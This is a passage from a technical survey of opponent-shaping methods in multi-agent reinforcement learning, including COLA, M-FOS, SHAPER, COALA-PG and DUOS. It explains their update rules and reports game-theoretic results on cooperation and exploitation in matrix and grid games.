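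COLA requires access to both players' losses and parameters, and Willi and colleagues tested it only in two-player games with at most five parameters per player. A COLA agent's model of the other player is correct only if that player uses the matching COLA update, whereas LOLA's model would be accurate against a naive learner. Two designers working separately might also find different solutions to the same equations, although repeated training runs produced very similar updates in Willi and colleagues' tests.

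### Consistency does not preserve stable fixed points

Earlier work by Letcher suggested that LOLA fails to preserve stable fixed points because each agent wrongly treats the other as naive. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates, which correct this mistake, can also fail to preserve them.

The tandem game is again the counterexample. On the line s = 1, the update −½(s − 2) equals ½, so both riders pedal harder and leave the line. The other solution, −2(s + 1), equals −4 there, so both riders pedal less hard and also leave the line. Willi and colleagues also proved that, for any positive look-ahead rate, no linear solution preserves more than one of the infinitely many fixed points.

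Solving their equations for η = 0.1 shows how much consistency helps. The row for consistent updates uses the solution that higher-order LOLA converges to.

| Method used by both riders | Final value of x + y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| LOLA, exact | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA, all three terms of the expansion | 1.33 | 0.44 |

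When the players model each other correctly, their average loss at this look-ahead rate is roughly half as large. With consistent updates, the average loss is 2η, so it grows with the look-ahead rate. At η = 1, the riders settle at s = 2 with an average loss of 2. COLA's ability to converge at high rates is a mixed benefit in this game because the players converge to a worse outcome at those rates.

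A related method helps to isolate the cause. In competitive gradient descent, which Schäfer and Anandkumar introduced in *Competitive Gradient Descent* (2019), the players choose their steps together so that each is the best reply to the other in a simplified local version of the game. The steps Δ₁ and Δ₂ satisfy

Δ₁ = −η(∇₁L₁ + (∇₁∇₂L₁)Δ₂)

Δ₂ = −η(∇₂L₂ + (∇₂∇₁L₂)Δ₁)

Both players correctly predict each other's step within this local game. The equations are linear, so a program can solve them directly or approximate the solution with a series whose terms each add another round of anticipation. Schäfer and Anandkumar stated that this series would recover higher-order LOLA. If so, the full method would already have given a formula for infinite-order LOLA, and COLA's networks would have been unnecessary.

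Willi and colleagues proved the claim wrong. The equation for Δ₁ includes the value of Δ₂ but not its derivative with respect to player 1's parameters, so it has no shaping term. The first term of the series gives naive learning, the first two together give LookAhead, and adding more terms gives higher-order versions of LookAhead.

In the tandem game, competitive gradient descent changes each rider's force by −2η(s − 1)/(1 + 2η), which is zero when s = 1, so it preserves every stable fixed point. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents defect even at a look-ahead rate of 1. They anticipate the opponent accurately but don't try to influence it, and the method has the same strengths and weaknesses as LookAhead. COLA agents also anticipate the opponent accurately, but they do try to influence it, and they move away from the fixed points. This suggests that the instability comes more from trying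 to influence the opponent than from the mistaken forecast.

Letcher and colleagues' point about timing explains why. Each consistent rider knows what step the other will take from the current position. But each also acts as if it moved first, assuming that changing its own force now would change the other's step, even though both choose their steps at the same moment.

### No method converges in every game

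Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no "reasonable" algorithm can guarantee convergence from every starting point, even without a shaping term. A reasonable algorithm here is one that stops only where every player's gradient is zero and avoids strict maxima, which are fixed points where every player could lower its loss by moving a little in any direction.

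Letcher constructed a two-player game whose only fixed point is a strict maximum. Both losses rise to infinity as the players move far away from it. A reasonable algorithm can't stop at the fixed point or anywhere else, so it must either move around forever or send both losses to infinity.

A second game shows that existing methods do move around forever. Player 1's loss is

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

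and player 2's loss is −L₁. Near the origin, the squared terms reward each player for moving away. Further out, the fourth powers push them back. Letcher proved that naive learning, LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent all keep circling in this game from almost every starting point when their learning rates are small.

This doesn't contradict the SOS theorem, which applies only to players who start near a stable fixed point, because this game has none. Having one may not help much, though, since Letcher also showed how to add a stable fixed point whose region of attraction is so small that a randomly initialised algorithm will miss it with any desired probability below 1. Whether such games arise in practical applications is an open question. Letcher noted that endless cycling might be acceptable in some settings but could be dangerous in self-driving cars.

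Levi and colleagues disagree that an algorithm must avoid strict maxima. In Letcher's first game, they had each player sample several replies by the opponent, assume the opponent would choose the best one, and take a gradient step. Pairs of these players converged to the strict maximum, where each gets a return of 0. Players who cycle usually have returns below −1 at the worst points. If one player stays at the maximum while the other switches to its best reply, the player who stays gets −0.654. Staying at the maximum protects a player from the worst parts of the cycle, but both players give up improvements available nearby.

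### Choosing when not to lead

*The Danger Of Arrogance* also gives a general account of when mutual shaping fails. In economics, a Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player will see it and choose a best reply. LOLA approximates a Stackelberg leader by assuming the opponent will take one gradient step towards its best reply. Methods that look further ahead approximate a Stackelberg leader more closely.

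Leading works well for both players if they prefer the same outcome, as in Stag Hunt, where both want to hunt stag. Levi and colleagues call a game "non-coincidental" if two players who both play their leader strategies do not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Chicken is one example, because a leader goes straight and expects the other player to swerve, so two leaders crash.

Mutual leading also fails in the tandem game. Levi and colleagues limited each rider's force to between −2 and 3. A leader chooses 3, expecting the other rider to choose −2, which would give the leader a return of 5 and the follower −5. When both lead, the total force is 6 and each gets a return of −30. Approximating leadership more accurately would therefore make these failures worse.

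Their remedy is to let a player maximise something other than its own return, while still assuming that the opponent will respond selfishly. The player can maximise the lower of the two players' returns, or minimise the gap between them. The table shows the returns in the restricted tandem game, with rider 1's return first.

| | Rider 2 maximises its own return | Rider 2 maximises the lower return |
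|---|---|---|
| Rider 1 maximises its own return | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Rider 1 maximises the lower return | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Rider 1 gets a higher return by maximising the lower of the two riders' returns, whatever rider 2 does, so a selfish rider has a reason to adopt a less selfish objective. This holds only if the other rider also acts as a leader and expects a best reply. Against a rider who actually yields, maximising one's own return is still better.

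An agent that doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces can find out by trying each objective. Levi and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Function Search, runs several training episodes against the same opponent and resets both players' policies after each one. It tries different objectives in parallel and increasingly uses those that have earned it the highest return.

They tested the algorithm in Chicken, using exact LOLA to make the updates for each objective. Against naive learners, it soon chose to maximise its own return and did as well as exact LOLA. When two copies played each other, both stopped maximising their own returns and avoided the crashes that occurred between pairs of ordinary exact LOLA agents.

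The agent learns that leading can be harmful only by experiencing it, so some early episodes against another leader still end in crashes. It also needs an opponent that will restart its learning several times, and a designer who has included a suitable objective in the list. No single objective in Levi and colleagues' list worked in every game they studied. Maximising the lower return works in Chicken but fails in a game where two players want to meet and prefer different venues, because it gives them no way to agree on one.

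## Learning to shape over many updates without derivatives

In the bargaining game, LOLA undervalued refusals because it counted their effect on only the proposer's next update. Its direct successors account for at most a few updates, while an opponent may make hundreds.

This short-sightedness hurts LOLA in iterated matching pennies. Lu and colleagues had agents play against a naive learner over 100 of its updates. LOLA earned 0.02 points per round because it settled at the equilibrium, where neither player can gain. Their own method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), earned 0.20 by repeatedly leading the naive learner into predictable play and then exploiting it.

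### Why longer look-ahead is expensive

An obvious remedy is to differentiate through more simulated updates. Let θ₂(k) be the opponent's parameters after k simulated naive steps, and let D(k) be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to θ₁. Differentiating the naive update gives

D(k+1) = (I + ηH(k)) D(k) + ηM(k)

H(k) contains the second derivatives of V₂ with respect to the opponent's own parameters, and M(k) contains the mixed second derivatives that LOLA already needs. Since D(0) is zero, one step gives D(1) = ηM(0), which is LOLA's shaping effect. Each further step multiplies the earlier result by another matrix. An agent that learns from sampled play has to estimate all these matrices, and the estimation errors compound. The product can also grow quickly. If ηH(k) has an eigenvalue of 0.1 at every step, 50 steps magnify the effect in that direction more than a hundredfold.

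Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made the main gradient-based attempt to look further ahead. Their method is Meta-MAPG, which Shcherbinin and colleagues later used to isolate the effect of shaping. It searches for a good starting policy. From that start, the agent and its opponent both follow ordinary policy gradients for L updates, and agent 1 chooses θ₁(0) to maximise its total return along the way. The gradient of its return after ℓ updates is

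E[ R₁(τ_ℓ) ( ∇ log π₁(τ₀) + Σₖ ∇ log π₁(τₖ) + Σₖ ∇ log π₂(τₖ) ) ]

Here τₖ is the play after k updates, the sums run from 1 to ℓ, and all gradients are with respect to θ₁(0). The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, the sum over π₁ is the term for the agent's own learning, and the sum over π₂ is the term for the opponent's learning.

An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the sum over π₂. The spiralling game, with V₁ = xy and V₂ = −xy, shows why that is a mistake. Suppose agent 1 starts at x, the opponent starts at y = 1, and each takes one step of size 0.1. Agent 1's return is then (x + 0.1)(1 − 0.1x), which peaks at 2.55 when x = 4.95. Meta-PG treats the opponent's new position as a constant, so it computes a slope of 1 − 0.1x and keeps raising x until it reaches 10, where the return is zero. Starting at x = 0 would have returned 0.1. In Kim and colleagues' version of this game,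 with randomly chosen opponents, Meta-PG also got worse during training, while Meta-MAPG improved steadily.

Meta-MAPG learned to make short-term sacrifices. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, it lost slightly at first and won much more after the opponent had updated twice. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it began by cooperating and later exploited the opponent's cooperation. Its total reward over the series of updates was 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. With opponents unlike those in training, the totals were 11.12 for Meta-MAPG and 7.60 for Meta-PG. The sum over π₂ made little difference when two agents shared one reward for making a simulated robot run, since the partner's learning already helped agent 1.

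Meta-MAPG needs the opponent's parameters during training. Kim and colleagues also tried a fitted opponent model, which performed worse but still beat Meta-PG. The method controls only the agent's starting policy, after which the agent follows its own gradient like any naive learner. According to Lu and colleagues, Meta-MAPG could handle only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma, while they wanted to plan over 100.

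### The meta-game

M-FOS avoids these derivatives by treating a whole episode as one move in a larger game, the meta-game. For two players, its parts are:

- **State:** the policies that both players used in the previous episode, (θ₁(t−1), θ₂(t−1)).
- **Action:** the policy θ₁(t) that agent 1 will use in the next episode.
- **Reward:** agent 1's return in that episode, V₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)).
- **Transition:** the opponent's learning rule, which turns θ₂(t) into θ₂(t+1).

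A meta-policy μ chooses the action based on what agent 1 can observe of the state. The goal is to maximise the total reward over a trial, which is a series of T episodes with one learning opponent.

Shaping then becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single agent. The policy gradient for μ is

E[ Σₜ ∇ log μ(θ₁(t) | state) × (V₁ in episode t + … + V₁ in episode T) ]

The opponent's learning rule determines which states follow, but its derivatives don't appear in the formula. The agent only needs to try different policies and record its returns as the opponent learns.

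Training works as follows:

1. Give both players new starting policies.
2. Play an episode.
3. Let the opponent update by its own rule, and let the meta-policy choose agent 1's next policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trial ends.
5. Adjust the meta-policy to raise the total return, and start again with a new opponent.

Lu and colleagues used two optimisers for the last step. One was PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many copies of the meta-policy and keeps the best ones.

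M-FOS is "model-free" in that it has no model of how the opponent learns, but it can still use a great deal of information. In the small matrix games, the meta-policy was a network that received both players' exact policies and produced the parameters of agent 1's next policy. Lu and colleagues also computed the returns exactly. The agent had to rely on records of play only in the Coin Game, where one recurrent network processed the previous episode and passed a summary to a second network, which chose the moves.

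When two M-FOS agents train together, neither differentiates through the other's learning, so they avoid the infinite regress of higher-order LOLA. But as independent learners in the meta-game, they can still end up in a bad equilibrium, just as naive learners can in the original game. Lu and colleagues therefore paired each M-FOS agent with a naive learner with probability λ and with another M-FOS agent otherwise. They slowly lowered λ from 1 to 0, so the agents first learned to shape naive learners and then gradually adapted to each other.

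### What M-FOS learned

Lu and colleagues' main results for the prisoner's dilemma use whichever optimiser did better against each opponent, but the table shows the two optimisers separately. Each cell gives the average reward per round, first for M-FOS and then for its opponent. M-MAML is a variant of Meta-MAPG that uses exact gradients, so it can plan over all 100 updates.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
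|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01, −1.01 | not reported |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS did far better than LOLA, which scored −1.30 to the naive learner's −1.52. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often enough, and then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner scored −2.14 against M-FOS, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. A fixed extortionate strategy can't push an opponent below −2 for long, but M-FOS could because the naive learner needed several updates to respond to each change of policy.

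The result against LOLA depends on the optimiser. The genetic algorithm found a meta-policy that exploited LOLA, confirming Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that some method could. With PPO, the two agents almost always cooperated and scored the same. An agent that plans over a long horizon therefore won't necessarily learn to exploit LOLA.

To remove the advantage M-FOS gained from facing slow learners, Lu and colleagues also trained it against an opponent that could see its next policy and compute a nearly optimal reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. The two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line, as with Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies, although nobody had programmed extortion into M-FOS. If the opponent always cooperated, it would score about −1.58 when M-FOS scored −0.71, so M-FOS would gain about three times as much as its opponent relative to mutual defection.

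In self-play, M-FOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. In Chicken, they scored −0.01 on average and avoided the crashes that pairs of LOLA agents suffer.

Against a LOLA agent in Chicken, however, M-FOS scored −0.94 while LOLA scored 0.87. M-FOS planned further ahead, but after its first update LOLA committed to going straight, and M-FOS, which had started from a random policy, had to give way. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

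In a Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. The PPO learner gradually took a larger share of coins of its own colour when it faced M-FOS, which suggests that M-FOS was shaping its learning. Later work, described below, gives reasons to be careful with scores from this game.

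M-FOS steered its opponents' learning to exploit them because exploiting them maximised its own reward. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, agents that instead maximised the average reward of both players used the same ability to lead every opponent they met to full mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Shaping with a fixed policy

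M-FOS can change its policy after every episode. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler agent that keeps one policy for the whole trial. In an inner loop, new opponents learn by gradient ascent against this fixed policy. In an outer loop, the agent adjusts the policy to raise its total return while the opponents learn. This resembles Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with a frozen tit-for-tat agent, except that here the fixed policy is learned.

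One version differentiates through the entire inner loop. The other uses evolution strategies, which need no derivatives. The agent adds random noise to its parameters, runs a full trial with each perturbed copy, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. If ε_p is the noise added to copy p, R_p is that copy's total return, N is the number of copies and σ sets the size of the noise, the estimated gradient is

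Σ_p ε_p R_p / (Nσ)

This method is simple but takes a lot of computation. Balaguer and colleagues used 10,000 outer updates, each with 256 copies and 50 opponent updates per copy, or 128 million opponent updates for each game.

In 12 two-player matrix games, both versions matched the best of several standard strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did better than all of them. Balaguer and colleagues then trained the differentiable version for a game in which four participants contribute to a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the agent divides it among the participants, aiming to maximise their average payoff. The trained policy produced more welfare than dividing the money equally or in proportion to contributions.

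The advantage persisted with 236 groups of human participants who played ten rounds, although the agent had trained only with simulated learners. When people dropped out, the researchers filled in random actions for them. These made up 39% of all responses, and the researchers later removed them, but many of the remaining participants had still played partly against random behaviour.

### One network with memory

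A fixed policy without memory fails in games such as matching pennies, because the opponent eventually learns the best reply to it. M-FOS has memory but divides it between two networks, which makes training harder. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHAPER, which replaces the two networks with one recurrent network.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information. History is what has happened in the current episode, such as whether the opponent has just defected. Context is what has happened over the whole trial, including how the opponent's behaviour has changed with learning. Ordinary recurrent agents clear their memory after every episode. SHAPER keeps its memory for the whole trial and clears it only when a new opponent arrives:

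action ~ π₁(· | history of this episode, context of the trial)

The network's parameters stay fixed during a trial, so it adapts to the opponent only through its memory. Evolution strategies update the parameters between trials. The network can therefore learn to cooperate early in a trial and defect later, without a separate meta-policy to control the switch.

The opponent usually updates on a batch of parallel games, while each copy of SHAPER's memory records only one. Khan and colleagues therefore tried mixing each memory with the average over the batch. This sped up M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to SHAPER.

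They compared the methods against naive PPO learners. "IPD in the Matrix" is a prisoner's dilemma on an 8 × 8 grid where agents see only part of the board. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, then fire a beam to start an interaction. The mix of coins an agent holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. The table lists the shaper's score first. Scores are per round for the two matrix games and per episode for the two grid games. M-FOS used evolution strategies in the grid games.

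| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | IPD in the Matrix | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |

SHAPER extorted almost everything it could in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the grid version, its opponent earned nearly as much as it did, and M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than their opponents. All three methods left both players much better off than two naive learners.

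In the grid version, SHAPER influenced its opponent partly by limiting which coins it could collect. During the opponent's early episodes, SHAPER picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. The opponent was left with "cooperate" coins, earned some reward from them and learned to collect more. This isn't possible in a matrix game, where one player can't take away the other's option to defect.

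Khan and colleagues ran two further tests of the role of memory. In the first, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, so the best response was to stop teaching it and exploit it. SHAPER scored −0.8, and an agent without context scored −1.25. In the second, they cleared SHAPER's memory after every episode of matching pennies. With two rounds per episode, its score fell from 0.5 to 0. With 100 rounds, it still scored 0.5, because one long episode provided enough information about the opponent's current policy.

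Khan and colleagues were surprised that the memoryless Good Shepherd scored highest in the Coin Game. They found that the board often reveals what has just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, both players have probably just gone for the same coin. They also found that an experienced agent could take so many coins that a new opponent never learned to play. They fixed this by changing how the agents saw the board, but the problem may have affected earlier results. A high score in the Coin Game can therefore reflect faster play rather than influence over what the opponent learns.

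Khan and colleagues also paired trained shapers with each other in IPD in the Matrix, without further training. Two copies of SHAPER scored about 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents about 16.3, while two Good Shepherd agents scored 0. When SHAPER was paired with M-FOS, they scored only 7.3 and 5.1. An agent that shapes naive learners well can therefore do badly with a shaper that learned different behaviour.

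### Giving each action the right credit

Evolution strategies score a whole trial without distinguishing which actions produced the result. Policy gradients can learn faster because they credit individual actions, but only if they do so correctly. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that earlier methods assigned credit incorrectly when the opponent learned from batches, and derived a correct estimator called COALA-PG.

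Suppose agent 1 plays B games in parallel against the same opponent. After each episode, the opponent makes one update based on all B games. An action in game b changes the rewards in the rest of that episode only in game b. It also changes the opponent's update, which affects the later episodes of every game.

Let C_b be agent 1's remaining reward in the current episode of game b, F_b its reward from all later episodes of game b, and F̄ the average of F_b over the batch. The naive estimator treats each game as if it were a separate trial:

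(1/B) Σ_b Σₜ ∇ log π₁(action) × (C_b + F_b)

COALA-PG uses

Σ_b Σₜ ∇ log π₁(action) × (C_b/B + F̄)

There are three differences:

- COALA-PG replaces F_b with F̄, because the opponent's update affects all the games.
- It adds up the terms from different games instead of averaging them. One action in a batch of B has only about 1/B of the influence on the update, and averaging would shrink this small signal again.
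- It divides the current reward C_b by B, which keeps immediate and later rewards in proportion.

A small example shows why the later rewards of the whole batch matter. Agent 1 plays B one-round prisoner's dilemmas, the opponent updates once, and they play a second round of each game. Agent 1 loses one point in each game where it cooperates in the first round. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the second round with probability 0.2 + 0.8s, where s is the share of first-round games in which agent 1 cooperated. Agent 1 gains two points in each game where the opponent cooperates in the second round.

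If agent 1 always cooperates in the first round instead of always defecting, it loses 1 point per game and gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Its average reward rises by 0.6, which is the correct slope of that reward with respect to its probability of cooperating.

With four games, one extra act of cooperation raises s by a quarter and the opponent's chance of cooperating by 0.2. That increase gains the agent 0.4 points in each game, or 1.6 in total, while the act itself loses the agent 1 point. The naive estimator includes only the 0.4 from the same game, so it gives a net loss of 0.6 for cooperating.

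| Estimator | Slope with 4 games | Slope with 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.6 | −0.98 |
| M-FOS | −2.4 | −98.4 |
| COALA-PG | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct value | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The M-FOS row uses the policy-gradient rule that Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from Lu and colleagues' public code. The rule averages later rewards over the batch but doesn't divide the current reward by the batch size B, so current rewards dominate as the batch grows. The exact-return experiments in matrix games avoid this problem because the opponent doesn't learn from sampled batches.

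Khan and colleagues' results fit this diagnosis. In IPD in the Matrix, M-FOS scored 7.42 when they trained it with PPO and 15.49 when they used evolution strategies, which don't require assigning credit to individual actions. They did not directly test what caused the difference.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that the COALA-PG estimator, which needs no derivatives of the opponent's update, is correct on average for opponents that learn from batches. They gave every method that avoids these derivatives the same recurrent network, with memory across episodes as in SHAPER. In the prisoner's dilemma, each trial had 20 episodes of ten rounds, and opponents learned from batches of 16 games. COALA-PG agents first taught naive opponents to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the trial. Agents using the naive or M-FOS estimator defected from the start and earned less.

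Agents then trained in a mixed group, where three quarters of their opponents were naive learners and the rest were other shapers. The agents weren't told which kind they faced. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents using the other two estimators defected. When a COALA-PG agent trained with an M-FOS agent, both cooperated and averaged about 0.85 on a scale where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. The naive learners were necessary, since COALA-PG agents that trained only with each other failed to cooperate.

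CleanUp-lite is a game used to test the method on longer sequences of actions. Two players share a small grid with an orchard and a river. They earn points by picking apples, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty, so each prefers that the other clean it. A player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps.

COALA-PG agents earned more against naive learners than agents trained with the other two estimators. Their opponents did more of the cleaning and zapped less often. The naive learners also earned more than against the other shapers, because the river stayed cleaner and more apples grew. Pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. These results come from five training runs per method and do not include a comparison with SHAPER's evolution strategies.

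In the mixed-group version of CleanUp-lite, the naive learners couldn't learn the game from scratch within a trial's five episodes, so Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the shapers, which already knew how to play. The result shows that COALA-PG can influence how competent players adapt, but not that it can guide a beginner who is learning the game for the first time.

### What the methods cost

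All these methods need a large number of trials, and each trial contains many opponent updates. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, derived an upper limit on how much experience is enough. They studied a simplified M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid and keeps a table of values. For agents that observe past play, the limit grows in proportion to

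(|S||A|)^(2nh)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the original game, n is the number of players and h is the length of the record that the agent uses. In matching pennies with two players, this is 16^h, so remembering one more round multiplies the limit by 16.

Fung and colleagues found that training times in a reduced version of matching pennies were broadly consistent with this growth, for records of two to four rounds. Even in this game, the version that observes exact policies needed a table too large for memory. The analysis covers only naive opponents, and its limit applies to one table-based algorithm. Neural networks may need much less training because they can generalise between similar situations, as SHAPER's results on larger grids suggest.

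The methods also differ in the information they require:

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAPG | The opponent's parameters or a fitted model, and derivatives through its updates | Its own observations and rewards, with further gradient updates |
| M-FOS, matrix games | Both players' exact policies and agent 1's returns | Both players' exact policies |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | Records of play and agent 1's rewards | Records of play |
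| Good Shepherd | Agent 1's returns, and in one version derivatives through the opponents' updates | Only the current state of the game |
| SHAPER | Records of play and agent 1's returns | Memory of earlier episodes with the same opponent |
| COALA-PG | Records of play, agent 1's rewards, and knowledge of when the opponent updates and on which games | Memory of earlier episodes with the same opponent |

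Except for Meta-MAPG and the differentiable version of Good Shepherd, these methods don't need a differentiable form of the opponent's learning rule. They do need an opponent they can restart thousands of times, so that the shaper can learn how its behavior affects what the opponent learns. This is possible with a simulated learner, but the Cooperative AI Foundation noted that the need for restarts is a serious obstacle in settings such as autonomous driving, where a failed training episode could kill someone.

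## Testing whether an agent shapes others and who gains

An agent can earn a high return against a learner without influencing what the learner learns. In the Coin Game, for example, an experienced player can reach the coins first. A test of shaping therefore needs a comparison that shows how the opponent would have learned without the agent's influence. It also needs opponents the agent did not train against, because the agent may have learned only how to handle familiar ones. Finally, it must measure the opponent's return, since an agent can gain by making both players better off or by making the opponent worse off.

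Balaguer and colleagues noted that most evaluations of multi-agent learning had used opponents that did not learn, and argued for scoring agents over the whole period in which others adapt to them. Lee and colleagues did this on a larger scale with DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) and eight other entrants.

### How DUOS learns an update rule

Researchers derived LOLA's update by hand. DUOS learns its update from experience, using two neural networks. The inner network is the policy that plays the game. The meta-network is the update rule, which changes the policy after every match of 20 rounds. In the matrix games, it treats the opening round and each of the four possible previous outcomes as separate states. For each state, it reads four things from the last match:

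- the share of rounds spent in that state;
- how often the opponent cooperated there;
- the agent's own probability of cooperating there;
- the agent's average reward there.

The meta-network also takes the agent's own payoff table as input and keeps a memory of earlier matches. For each state, it outputs a change between −1 and 1 in the log-odds of cooperating, and a fitting procedure adjusts the inner network to produce that change.

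Lee and colleagues trained the meta-network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. At first, copies of DUOS and naive learners each made up 40% of the opponents, while players that almost always cooperate and players that almost always defect each made up 10%. The objective averages the agent's return over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, so the agent has to learn quickly and keep its gains.

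Training adds random noise to every change that the meta-network proposes. The gradient estimate for the change after match k is

(Gₖ − bₖ) ∇ log P(changeₖ | history)

Gₖ is the agent's weighted return from all later matches. The baseline bₖ is the average of the same quantity in three other lifetimes with the same opponent and starting policies. A noisy change that leads to above-average returns becomes more likely in similar situations. As in M-FOS, the calculation does not differentiate through the opponent's learning.

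When two copies of DUOS play each other, training credits each with the average of their two returns, so the objective rewards joint success in self-play. Against all other agents, it rewards only DUOS's own return.

The researchers then tried to make the rule harder to exploit. In each of six more rounds, they froze the rule, trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and added that opponent to the training population. They measured exploitability as the extra reward a specially trained opponent could earn compared with a standard strategy. The extra rounds cut exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

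After training, the meta-network stays fixed and only the inner network changes. DUOS observes the opponent's moves but not its policy, payoffs or learning rule.

### Comparing a changing policy with a frozen one

Lee and colleagues used the conventional prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. At the start of a 50-match lifetime, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

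To test whether DUOS's changing behaviour had caused this, the researchers used its final policy from each lifetime, unchanged, from the first match. The naive learner started from the same policy as before.

| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final policy, fixed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
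| DUOS's reward per round, lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy exploits a learner that already cooperates, but a new learner trained against it from the start learns to defect. The earlier policies must therefore have taught the learner to cooperate. This is good evidence of shaping, and the pattern held in all five training seeds.

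The test doesn't rule out that another fixed policy, perhaps one from the middle of a lifetime, would have taught the learner just as well. It also doesn't show that DUOS adapts its teaching to each learner. An experimenter could test that by recording DUOS's sequence of policies against one learner and replaying it to another. If the second learner cooperated just as much, a fixed schedule would be enough to teach cooperation.

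If a frozen agent instead produces as much cooperation as an adapting one, the agent may still be influencing its partner. For example, the agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) has a cooperative policy and a punishing one. It keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's moves have made it than it would expect with a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

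In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6 points and mutual defection gives 2. Two PPO learners ended at 2. When a PPO learner was paired with a frozen version of the shaping agent, the pair reached 5.99, and the total was the same with a version that was still learning its two policies. Comparing these two versions would show no effect of the agent's continued learning, even though both steered the PPO learner away from defection. A third version, which always used its cooperative policy, earned 0.7 points per round while the PPO learner earned 3.7. The threat of punishment, rather than cooperation alone, led the PPO learner to cooperate.

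A frozen-copy test shows whether an agent's influence comes from a fixed strategy or a changing one. For an agent such as SHAPER, whose parameters never change during a trial, the equivalent test is to clear its memory between episodes, as Khan and colleagues did.

### A tournament with unfamiliar opponents

Lee and colleagues also ran a round-robin tournament in each of five games. In the matrix games, every pairing played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. DUOS had never played against any of the other shapers before, and the naive learner in the matrix games learned faster than any DUOS had played against in training. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

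The entrants had very different information in the matrix games:

- M-FOS, the naive learner and Reciprocator, a method that shapes opponents through an extra reward tied to their returns, received the opponent's policy after every match. Reciprocator also received the opponent's payoffs and played 2,048 practice matches before each update.
- LOLA and POLA fitted a model to the opponent's moves, knew both players' payoffs and assumed that the opponent was a naive learner.
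- A second version of M-FOS saw the moves in the last match and its own policy.
- DUOS saw the moves in the last match, its own policy and its own payoffs.
- SHAPER and COALA-PG had only their own history of play.

The table gives each entrant's average reward across its opponents, excluding self-play, rescaled so that the best entrant in each game scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean of all five |
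|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
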